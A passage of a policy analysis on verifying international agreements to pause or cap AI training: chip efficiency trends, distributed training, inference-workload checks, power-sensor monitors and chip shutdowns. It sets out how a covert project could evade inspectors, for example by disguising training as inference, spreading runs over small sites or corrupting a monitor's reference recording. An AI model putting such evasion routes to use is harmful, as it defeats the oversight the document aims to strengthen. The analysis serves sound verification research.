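MIRI's lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training applies to any further training of models that predate the agreement. Sixteen H100s would reach it in about six months, and 10,000 would reach it in about seven hours.

### How the number of chips needed falls

If *N*₀ chips are enough to build some AI system in a given time today, the number needed after *t* years is

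*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ / *k*^*t*

where *k* is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. At the historical estimate of *k* = 3, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need 100,000 / 81, or about 1,200, after four years. It would shrink from a site that satellites can easily spot to one whose cooling equipment could belong to a hotel.

Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest cluster inspectors have to find would shrink at the same rate. The draft's limit of 16 H100s would fall to one H100 after two and a half years and to a fifth of one after four. Ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. The team isn't sure that anyone could monitor those, and thinks it would be wrong to try. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the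 change. That would keep the rules up to date, but inspectors would still have to find the smaller clusters.

The formula assumes steady progress, but progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. After another jump like that, inspectors could be looking for clusters seven times larger than a violator would need. Scher and colleagues also worry about approaches other than deep learning, the family of methods behind all today's leading models. Such an approach might need far less computing, and they concede that their agreement would not be robust if one succeeded.

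A covert project's *k* depends on the methods it can get. Companies' secret improvements don't help the project unless it can steal or rediscover them.

### Newer estimates of the yearly gain

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the gains directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had reduced the computing needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, which makes *k* about 1.9.

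That is probably too low for the best companies. The experiment left out their secret methods and everything that happens after pretraining. It was also tiny, since 16 H100s could finish one of its largest runs in less than half an hour. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for big models. They also think the main benefit of new designs was to make much bigger runs possible, which a small-scale test can't measure.

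At the other extreme, there are rumours of tenfold gains each year. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought guesses that companies might get such a number by estimating how much computing last year's methods would have needed to match their newest model, then dividing by what the new model actually used. In his made-up example, last year's methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP and the new model used 3 × 10²⁵, so the gain is about threefold.

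But some methods work much better in large runs than in small ones, and companies' runs keep growing, so part of the measured gain may come from the bigger run. Davidson would rather test the new methods with last year's amount of computing, which in his example reduces the gain to 2.5-fold. This is also the right test for a covert project, because its stock of chips is roughly fixed.

Here is what each value of *k* would mean for a project that needs 100,000 chips today:

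| Yearly gain (*k*) | Basis | Chips needed after four years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | implied by the cheating branch of Plan A | 26,000 | 26 |
| 1.9 | calculated from Patel and Han's results | 8,000 | 14 |
| 3 | historical estimate | 1,200 | 8 |
| 10 | rumours about leading companies | 10 | 4 |

The last column is the least certain, because methods that work only in large runs would not help anyone with 16 chips. Even so, a treaty's compute limits might last a few years or a few decades, depending on *k*. Negotiators would be unwise to assume a *k* below 3 unless they had a convincing way to slow research.

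### What OpenAI's measurements can show

The newest evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Pachocki hopes AI companies will use the record to agree on common safety standards.

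METR, a group that evaluates AI models, analysed the numbers two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the data. Loss, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This doesn't mean that *k* has risen sevenfold, because loss also falls when a company trains with more computing. The curve reflects both larger runs and better methods. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten times as much computing lowers this loss by 0.1. With unchanged methods, OpenAI would have needed to increase its computing about 36-fold a year to produce the recent trend. If its training runs actually grew tenfold a year, better methods contributed a factor of 3.6, and if they grew threefold, the factor would be 12. To estimate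 *k* from the data, researchers need to know how much computing each model used and how OpenAI's loss responds to more computing.

A pseudonymous LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), also gives a fairly mundane explanation for the jump. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that solving the problem let it apply the research accumulated in that time all at once and use computing capacity it hadn't been able to exploit. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep trend comes partly from a backlog of research and partly from bigger training runs, and it would be a mistake to extend it for several years.

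The measurement could be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Recent models may also train more heavily on code, in which case a test made of code would overstate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured loss for openly available models on code, web text and other data, and found that the choice of data made little difference to his results.

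Pretraining loss also doesn't measure progress from post-training. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress must have come from elsewhere. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but lists drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and stresses that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

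To estimate how much this matters, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and which work through problems step by step, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best scores among all open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year. So about half of the progress, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%, came without any improvement in pretraining. He isn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a covert project could still improve its model even if it could never do another large pretraining run.

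METR's analysis is therefore a good reason to worry that *k* is higher than 3, but it isn't an estimate of *k*. Future progress could be even faster. Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI making some of the discoveries.

### Whether chip limits would slow research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a limit on chips might also slow gains in efficiency. In the study of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 that Scher cites, Barnett of MIRI checked how much such a limit would have helped in the past. He listed 36 pretraining improvements that the models' developers had used, then estimated from the original papers how much computing the experiments behind them had taken.

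About two-thirds of the improvements needed less hardware than 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, and about two-thirds took less than 10²² FLOP. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Sixteen H100s could repeat all the experiments in their paper in under two hours. A quarter of the improvements took a negligible number of operations. Several of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so confirming that they worked didn't require a full training run.

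Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would not dramatically slow algorithmic progress. If all the improvements had contributed equally, blocking one-third of them would have lowered *k* from 3 to about 2.1. After four years, a project that originally needed 100,000 chips would need about 5,300 instead of 1,200. That delay is useful, but far too short for a halt that might have to last decades.

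His numbers could be wrong in either direction. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many don't include later tests of whether an idea holds up in large models. Including that work would make chip limits look more effective. But researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. If they had only 16 chips, they would probably run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and look for improvements that need little compute to test.

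The computing used to develop a typical improvement has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, counting only improvements that took a significant amount. If that growth continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, far beyond what MIRI's draft would allow without monitoring. The growth could mean that discoveries requiring little computing are running out, or that researchers use whatever computing they have. Barnett does find that researchers with more hardware ran bigger experiments.

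Using AI models as researchers complicates this further. Davidson (2026) estimates in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing for experiments. He thinks this rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage, though it could still start to matter later. A covert project could also use existing models to do research, but the chips running them would not be available to test their ideas.

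### Whether ideas have to work at scale

Limits on research would be more effective if small experiments often failed to predict what works at large scale. In a hypothetical example from Davidson, one well-known design saves only 10% of the computing in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone with a few chips might test that design, see little benefit and drop it. Other ideas work well in small models but fail in large ones.

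Under MIRI's draft, a researcher with 16 H100s could run a test of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days. Larger legal tests would take place in front of inspectors, who would allow only approved methods. This would be a serious obstacle for a company or a small group, but much less of one for a government with 10,000 hidden chips, which could run a test a hundred times as large as the researcher's in three days. The need for large tests would therefore mostly stop people without a hidden cluster, who are also the people whose new methods a covert project would otherwise copy.

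Patel and Han's results suggest that a research ban would also have to cover work on training data, at least if their finding holds for larger models. MIRI's draft does count selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models. But cleaning up a collection of text looks like ordinary software work, and people have many legitimate reasons to do it. Patel and Han also relay an observation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could make much of this kind of progress by trial and error.

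If a ban cut progress to a tenth, the top of Scher's range for research effort, *k* would be about 1.12, and a project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would still need 64,000 after four years. Progress might not fall that far, because a small group that keeps working can pick the most promising ideas. Still, no other measure in the plans would lower *k* nearly as much, but the ban is also very hard to verify.

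### Training across many sites

A hidden stock of chips is more useful if its owner can combine chips in different places. In distributed training, each site typically works on a different part of the data, and the sites exchange updates to produce one model. This exchange is difficult because ordinary internet connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of just searching for secret data centers, partly because training can be distributed across sites. Several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a run that would otherwise need one large, conspicuous building.

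MIRI's treaty draft tried to rule this out by counting chips that work together over a network as one cluster, even if each group is below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. But this rule isn't much use if nobody notices the network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that someone could spread thousands of chips over many small sites and, if inspectors found one, deny that it was part of anything larger.

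MIRI built a simulator based on published experiments to see how serious this was. People have trained models over the internet, such as INTELLECT-1 in 2024, but MIRI had to extrapolate to larger runs than anyone had attempted. In response to the results, the team added a limit on memory. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s, would have to be registered even if its processing speed were below the limit. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered clusters and multiplies the number of sites needed by five.

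A network like that would have tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that no technician would ever report the network. Inspectors who examined one site might also find evidence that led them to the others, and the initial search for chips should leave few available for such a network. MIRI concludes that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret.

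That argument seems right for a very large run on very small sites. At 40% use, a frontier-scale run of 10²⁷ FLOP in one year takes about 79,000 H100s, or about 5,000 sites with 16 chips each, before allowing for slow connections. If each site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery during the year, and discoveries were independent, the chance of keeping them all secret would be less than 1%. The argument is much weaker for a run at the treaty's own limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Over one year, that run would take only about 80 chips at five sites, and the same odds would give a better than 99% chance of secrecy.

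It also applies less well to governments. A government already hiding its chips from the register has no reason to keep each site below 16 chips. It could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 5 MW. With the 3% yearly chance of discovery per site assumed in the previous section, it would have a 54% chance of keeping all 20 secret for a year. The amount of useful training it could do in that time depends on how much efficiency it would lose to slow connections between the sites. MIRI had not yet published the full report on its simulator when it announced the results in April 2026, so outsiders could not check its answer.

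## Whether inspectors can tell what declared chips are doing

Most of the world's AI chips would be on the register, in buildings that inspectors could visit. Under MIRI's draft, and in the first year of Plan A, these chips would go on running existing models while inspectors checked that nobody was using them to train new ones. Inspectors can't check that by looking at the chips, because the same hardware can do either job. They need evidence from the operator about what the chips are computing. The operator may be hiding something, and even an honest one has commercial and military secrets to protect.

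### How AI can improve without a bigger training run

A limit on training compute relies on more capable AI needing more training. But developers can also get better results through inference-time scaling, which means using more computing power each time they run a model. The model can work on a problem for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best one.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts. With 100 independent attempts it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and with 500 attempts a 99% chance. This only helps if somebody can recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program that has to pass a test and hard for a business plan. Where it does help, the system becomes far more capable without any further training. In its introduction to a podcast interview with Toby Ord, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes this as a general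 shift in which making models bigger matters less than it used to, but they keep getting more powerful by other methods.

A training limit would not cover the computing used to run models, which can be large. Ten thousand H100s running a model for a year at 40% of their peak speed perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 100 times MIRI's training limit.

A training limit still does some good, because the developer has to pay for extra inference again on every task, and a weak model may fail however many times it tries. Heavy inference also takes a lot of chips, so it is more useful to the owner of a big declared data center than to someone with a small hidden stock of chips. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* partly close the gap that a training limit leaves by also limiting the speed of the hardware, whatever it is used for.

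Reinforcement learning makes the line between training and inference harder to draw. Generating the attempts that a model learns from is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Only the weight updates that follow change the model. A treaty would have to specify whether generating those attempts counts towards the training limit. Inspectors also couldn't clear a data center just because its work looked like inference. They would need to know which model was running and what its outputs were for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concentrates on pretraining, but says that governments may later have to coordinate on inference and post-training too.

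### What each check can establish

A working system would combine several of these checks:

| Check | What inspectors learn | Main cost | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record network traffic | what crossed the monitored cables, and when | a recording device on every cable | customers' text, code, possibly model weights |
| Commit to the records | whether anyone has changed a record since making it | storing the full records | timing and volume of the traffic |
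| Re-run a random sample | whether the declared model produced those outputs | extra chips, and software with repeatable results | everything the re-running machine sees |
| Account for total compute and memory | how much capacity is left for undeclared work | measuring equipment, some lost working time | how busy and efficient the site is |
| Limit the links between servers | that large training runs there would be very slow | less freedom in how owners use the site | almost none |
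| Switch the chips off | that the chips are doing nothing | all the income from the chips | almost none |

The checks that reveal the most about permitted work also put the most secrets at risk.

### Recording and re-running

A network tap copies the traffic in a cable. With optical fibre, a passive splitter can divert some of the light without interrupting the connection. Verifiers would put taps around a group of servers to record the requests going in and the answers coming out.

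A foreign inspector who received this traffic could read customers' conversations. The tap would therefore send the inspector only a hash of each record, a short commitment of the kind in the Oxford Martin plan, and the operator would keep the full records in the building. Text records take little storage. A rack of servers that handles 100 kilobytes of text a second produces less than 9 gigabytes a day.

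Once the hashes have arrived, the verifier chooses some records at random. The operator can't predict which ones and can't rewrite them undetected, because the hashes would no longer match. The verifier then feeds the records into a guarded machine, which runs the declared model on the same inputs and compares its outputs with the recorded ones.

An honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round numbers as they go, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *TOPLOC* deals with this by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's intermediate calculations and allowing small differences. In its tests, the method caught every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms, even across different types of chip. But it was designed to let customers check that a company is running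 the model they paid for, and a state would put much more effort into evading detection. Another option is software that always does the arithmetic in the same order. The AI company Thinking Machines reportedly loses only about 5% of its speed this way.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a true record, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

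1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Records checked | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | practically 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 95% |

If a fraction *f* of the records are false, about 3/*f* random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. When 1% are false, 300 checks work about as well on a billion records as on a million, because the sample is a small part of either total. But 1% of a billion is 10 million false records, so verifiers would also have to cap the computing behind each record.

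Repeating spot checks also makes hidden training easier to catch. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for these methods, simulates a device that hides a little training in its inference work. One round of checks has about a 46% chance of exposing it, and ten rounds have a more than 99.7% chance. The workloads are synthetic, so this result confirms the arithmetic more than it tests the method.

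False alarms limit how little cheating verifiers can detect by re-running declared work. If one honest re-run in 1,000 failed to match, 3,000 checks of an honest site would produce about three mismatches, as many as would be caused by 0.1% of the records being false. The false-alarm rate therefore has to be much lower than the smallest share of false records the verifiers want to catch. The two governments would also need to agree, before the first dispute, on how to decide whether a mismatch was a fault or a lie.

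The formula covers only records that exist. Suppose a data center keeps honest records of its chatbot service and no records of another job. Then *f* is zero, so the chance of detection is zero for any *n*, even if the verifier re-runs every record. Random checks are therefore useful only together with evidence that the records are complete.

### Accounting for all the capacity

One way to get that evidence is to compare the declared work with the work the chips could have done. Inspectors estimate how many chip-hours each declared job should take, add them up, and subtract the total from the chip-hours available.

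A site with 10,000 H100s has 1.68 million chip-hours a week. If the declared jobs account for 1.6 million of them, the other 80,000 (about 5%) would be enough for 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. After nine weeks, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. To rule out a violation over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of the site's capacity. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be far easier to check at this site, which couldn't reach it in a year even if it used all its chips for training.

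Accounting for 99% would be difficult. Chips break down, wait for data and are used less at night, so even an honest site has unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues list estimating how fast a given job could run on given hardware, and how much power it should draw, as an open problem.

Inspectors can account for memory in a similar way. They have the servers store random data that can't be compressed, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of it. A server that answers quickly and correctly must be holding the data, so that part of its memory can't contain an undeclared model. Filling all the memory erases whatever was there before, and the operator can then reload the approved model. The inspectors see only random data, so the check reveals no secrets, but the servers can't do other work while it runs.

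Electrical measurements offer another check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected that inspectors would find it hard to classify work from power use alone if a state was trying to fool them, but that it might be feasible if they could see the code for a while and collect labelled examples. A newer experiment, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), had more encouraging results. Kimpson put a sensor on the supply to a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to idling and inference only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When used as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training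 mixed with inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. But training a large model takes weeks, so verifiers could wait for repeated alarms before acting. A more serious weakness is the reference recording of permitted work. An incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which are easy to notice, but a corrupt one can make the monitor miss training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely and repeat it whenever the operator changed the permitted workload.

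### Slowing the links between servers

MIRI's team suggests that verifiers can make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of the connections between servers, without having to work out what the chips are doing. At one byte per weight, each training update to a model with a trillion weights is about a terabyte. Servers in an ordinary data center might exchange one every few seconds. Over a link limited to 10 megabytes a second, each update would take about 28 hours, but text would still get through easily.

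*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow ones to everything else. It describes limiting connections this way as one of the more promising methods, because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors never have to see the code. They would need to inspect the cables and keep monitoring them.

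The limit would inconvenience some legitimate users. Models that process or generate video need much more capacity than text-only models, so a limit that didn't hinder chatbots might rule out other products. The limit also depends on how much data training has to move. Researchers keep reducing that amount, so verifiers would have to review the limit regularly.

Joshua Clymer, who wrote the program for recognising data centers in satellite images, judged in 2026 that early prototypes of these inference checks would probably slow training very little, while stricter versions might delay it by a year or more. He later became more hopeful after talking to more people, and thought developers could get the stricter versions working at short notice and would probably have prototypes of some within months.

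### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues recommend building several systems that can each catch a violation without the others. The six layers they describe are all meant to show whether declared work follows the rules, whether known data centers are doing anything else, and whether undeclared data centers exist.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | the fullest view of what a chip is doing | suppliers that one side may not trust; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
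| Network taps | can work with existing chips | the strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running | can work with existing chips | unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | simple and ready to use | depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | simple, with precedents | depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
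| National intelligence | may not need the other side's cooperation | hard for third parties to confirm |

The team interviewed 18 experts and found a plausible answer to every practical problem it identified. That is a good reason to fund the research, but many of the technologies were still unbuilt designs in July 2025, and nobody had tested them against a determined opponent.

Baker and colleagues call the layers largely independent. This seems truer between the technical and human layers than within either group. For instance, taps and sensors would probably both send their data to small trusted computing clusters for analysis, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both layers. Likewise, a small and very loyal staff would make whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying all less effective.

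Neither government can easily trust such a cluster, because each could suspect that the other had put a hidden weakness in a chip at the factory. The team's list of unfinished work includes checking whether a scanned chip matches its published design, building tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and detecting code written to fool a partial re-run. The team also warns that verification could concentrate power. For example, if the equipment can also disable chips, the team suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action.

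### Proofs that don't reveal the model

Zero-knowledge proofs might remove the need for a machine that both sides trust. The operator shows that a model they committed to earlier produced a certain output, without revealing the model's weights. The verifier checks the proof on their own computer.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reports that the best methods for producing these proofs are thousands of times slower than ordinary inference, and some small experiments have measured a slowdown of more than a million times. Proving only a random sample of the output would make even that more practical. If proving a word took a million times as much computing as generating it, proving one word in a billion would use 0.1% of a site's capacity. A large site might produce a trillion words a day, so this would mean 1,000 proofs a day. If 0.1% of the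 site's records were false, those proofs would have a 63% chance each day of catching at least one. However, the proof for one word may also have to cover all the text before it, which could multiply the computing needed by thousands.

In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that produces proofs of which language model gave a response. Anthropic thinks these proofs could become one of the tools for checking compliance with limits on the pace of AI. Inspectors would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed the model, and find out what the other chips in the building were doing.

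### The hardware in 2026

The equipment is still at the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes two projects. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers for a government-funded team to attack. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, which should make its results more informative than a developer's own tests.

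Amodo has also graded progress on the 17 engineering tasks that Plan A's approach requires. *Fides* reports that 4 tasks were active, 6 had not started, 7 were not on track and 1 was uncertain. Those counts add up to 18, so at least one figure is wrong, but most of the tasks were clearly behind schedule or not started. Nobody had started on a full set of software for repeatable inference, and security for the re-running machines was not on track. Work on the re-running algorithms was active.

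Wiping memory was the uncertain task. In an early test, Amodo reportedly took about 24 hours to wipe one rack and left more than 100 terabytes untouched, enough space for many copies of a large model. Keeping disks out of the racks might cut the time to about 43 minutes, which would be bearable once a week but not once an hour.

Few people work on any of this. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article from August, describes a small group of engineers. In the wider research field, a May meeting on how outsiders could verify AI systems drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Money and staff could speed up some of the 17 tasks, but a system that has only run on one rack would still need testing at full scale before two rival governments relied on it.

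Much of the recent work also addresses only inference. If inspectors can confirm that declared chips run only permitted models, they can support a pause in training. If an agreement allows some training, they must also check that training, for example to confirm that a run stays below a FLOP limit. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes this as arguably harder and warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference. In Plan A's scenario, training resumes about a year after the deal begins, so the checks on training would have to be ready by then.

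Governments could still pause training by switching the chips off before any of these tools were ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) sees the tools as the way to reopen the data centers, so every month of delay in building them would add to the cost of a pause.

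## Whether a total halt is easier to verify than a compute cap

Inspectors don't need any of the equipment still in development to confirm that a chip has no power. Supporters of a halt therefore expect it to be easier to verify than a compute cap, under which data centers keep running permitted work. Supporters of a cap reply that a halt makes each hidden chip more dangerous and gives more people a reason to cheat. Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "halt" for several policies.

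### Three policies called a halt

A training halt stops large training runs but lets data centers go on running existing models. MIRI's draft and the first year of Plan A are examples. A chip shutdown switches off all AI chips. Dismantling goes further and removes the means of making new chips. One commenter in the discussion thread on Plan A suggests that the United States, its allies and China destroy many of their AI chips, the factories and the most advanced lithography machines, and disperse the engineering teams so that their knowledge is lost.

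The AI Futures Project calls a shutdown of AI development "Plan S" and counts dismantling as a variant. The group recommends Plan A but considers Plan S a serious proposal that might be better.

Here is what inspectors would have to show under each policy:

| Policy | Known chips | New chips | Hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | all training stays within the limit, and no other work is training in disguise | every chip goes to a monitored site | no hidden stock could break the cap and overtake the legal projects |
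| Training halt | the chips only run permitted models | every chip goes to a monitored site | no hidden stock could train a dangerous model |
| Chip shutdown | the chips are in place and have no power | every chip goes into guarded storage, or production has stopped | no hidden stock could train or run a dangerous model |
| Dismantling | owners really destroyed the chips they gave up, and any that remain are off or monitored | nobody is making AI chips or rebuilding the factories | no hidden stock could produce a dangerous model before it wears out |

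For someone inspecting a known data center, a training halt is more like a compute cap than a chip shutdown. A training halt and a cap both leave the machines running, so the inspector has to work out what the machines are doing.

### Electricity use at a silent data center

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, takes about 700 megawatt-hours of electricity on H100s, including cooling. A data center with 10,000 H100s uses about 88,000 megawatt-hours a year if it runs constantly, so the banned run would use less than 1% of that. Ordinary changes in customer demand could easily hide a run that small.

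If the chips are off and the building draws 50 kilowatts for lights and security, it uses about 440 megawatt-hours a year, and the same run would more than double that. An operator could bypass the meter with a generator, but powering the run would burn nearly 200,000 litres of diesel. Inspectors could also unplug the servers and seal the racks, then come back to check the seals.

A training halt offers no such contrast. Inspectors would still need the workload checks that engineers have so far tried only on a small scale. They would have slightly less work than under a cap because there would be fewer large permitted runs to measure. But even MIRI's draft allows training below its limits, and Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each exception is reasonable,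 but a cheater could disguise prohibited training as a permitted activity.

### Arguing about what is allowed

A ban on large training runs leaves less room for excuses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would presume that any unauthorised development above its limits was aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove a violator's intent. It also says how to count operations at different levels of numerical precision, so nobody could get under the limit by choosing a favourable unit.

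Plan A's rule is harder to apply because it limits capability. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says his team's biggest worry about Plan A is that regulators will approve something dangerous. He imagines a Chinese company working on continual learning, which would let AI systems improve rapidly on the job but might break the techniques that keep them safe. The Chinese regulator thinks the work is fine, while the American government finds it frightening. Even if inspectors reported exactly what the company was doing, that would not settle the dispute.

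Kokotajlo also worries that a company could disguise the training of a superintelligence as harmless safety research. Government auditors might not have the expertise to notice. Plan A's publication rule is meant to help by letting rival companies and foreign governments look for problems too. He thinks anyone who is really afraid of regulators' mistakes should choose Plan S.

Friedman points out that even with better monitoring equipment, the parties to Plan A would still have to trust the rules for classifying AI work, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. A cap on FLOP is clearer than a cap on capability, but inspectors still have to measure how close each run came to the limit.

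### Stopping chip production

A closed chip factory is easier to monitor than a running one. Inspectors have to keep track of every AI chip a running factory makes, but if the factory has closed, they only have to make sure that nobody restarts it or builds another.

However, the machines that print AI chips also print processors for phones and laptops. Destroying them all would cut off much of the world's supply of new computers. If governments kept some of the machines, inspectors would have to stay at the factories to check that none of the output was AI chips.

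Governments could stop the production of AI chips without halting AI development. Tom Davidson has proposed allowing algorithms to improve while preventing a large build-up of computing power. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a variant of Plan A that basically banned new data centers. Another commenter in the Plan A thread thinks heavily restricting chip supply could buy 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Inspectors would then have few new chips to track, though a covert project could use any algorithms that legal companies discovered.

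### What 100,000 hidden chips could achieve

A dangerous training run takes the same number of chips under a total halt as under a compute cap. MIRI's low limit makes much smaller clusters illegal, but if those are too small to be dangerous, inspectors can miss most of them without much risk. Inspectors would have to find the dangerous clusters under either policy.

The policies differ more in what a hidden project would gain. The AI Futures Project considers a covert project with 100,000 GPUs under each plan. Under Plan A, it would have little geopolitical value because the scenario has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 600,000 times as many. Under Plan S, the same project might be the most advanced in the world.

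The group imagines a version of 2040 in which governments have dismantled the chip industry and the economy has recovered. Negotiations over how to restart AI development safely are making no progress. The covert project has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as they were in 2030. It is a few years from automating AI research, and would probably have superintelligence a few years after that. The group isn't sure that events would unfold this way.

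That gain is about 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year, similar to the 1.4-fold implied by Plan A's cheating branch, but a halt might slow that growth. The table shows how long a project with 100,000 chips would take to finish the remaining work. It uses the simplified formula from the discussion of Plan A, which assumes that the work would take 100 million chips one year. The last column uses an invented failure rate of 10% of the chips each year and assumes that the project can't replace them.

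| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Time if no chips fail | Time if 10% fail each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.12-fold (a research ban cuts progress to a tenth) | 42 years | over 200 years |
| 1.4-fold (Plan A's cheating branch) | 17 years | 24 years |
| 2-fold | 9 years | 11 years |
| 3-fold (historical estimate) | 6 years | 7 years |

If a research ban worked well enough, a halt could probably outlast the hidden chips. But if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, closing every chip factory would delay a project using hidden chips by only about seven months. Closing the factories is therefore a strong defence against hidden chips only if governments can also restrict research, which is much harder to verify.

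### Staying ahead of a cheater

Kokotajlo thinks one advantage of Plan A is that governments can adjust the speed of legal development to stay ahead of a possible covert project. He says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that they couldn't simply go as fast as possible, because the covert project would probably be stealing much of their progress.

This protection is limited because Plan A pauses legal AI at the level of top human experts. If a covert project passed that level, the legal projects would still have far more AI systems, but not the most capable ones. Governments could regain the lead by allowing more capable legal AI, but they would then be building the systems they had paused to avoid. A fixed cap, such as the one in *A Narrow Path*, has the same problem once a covert project exceeds it.

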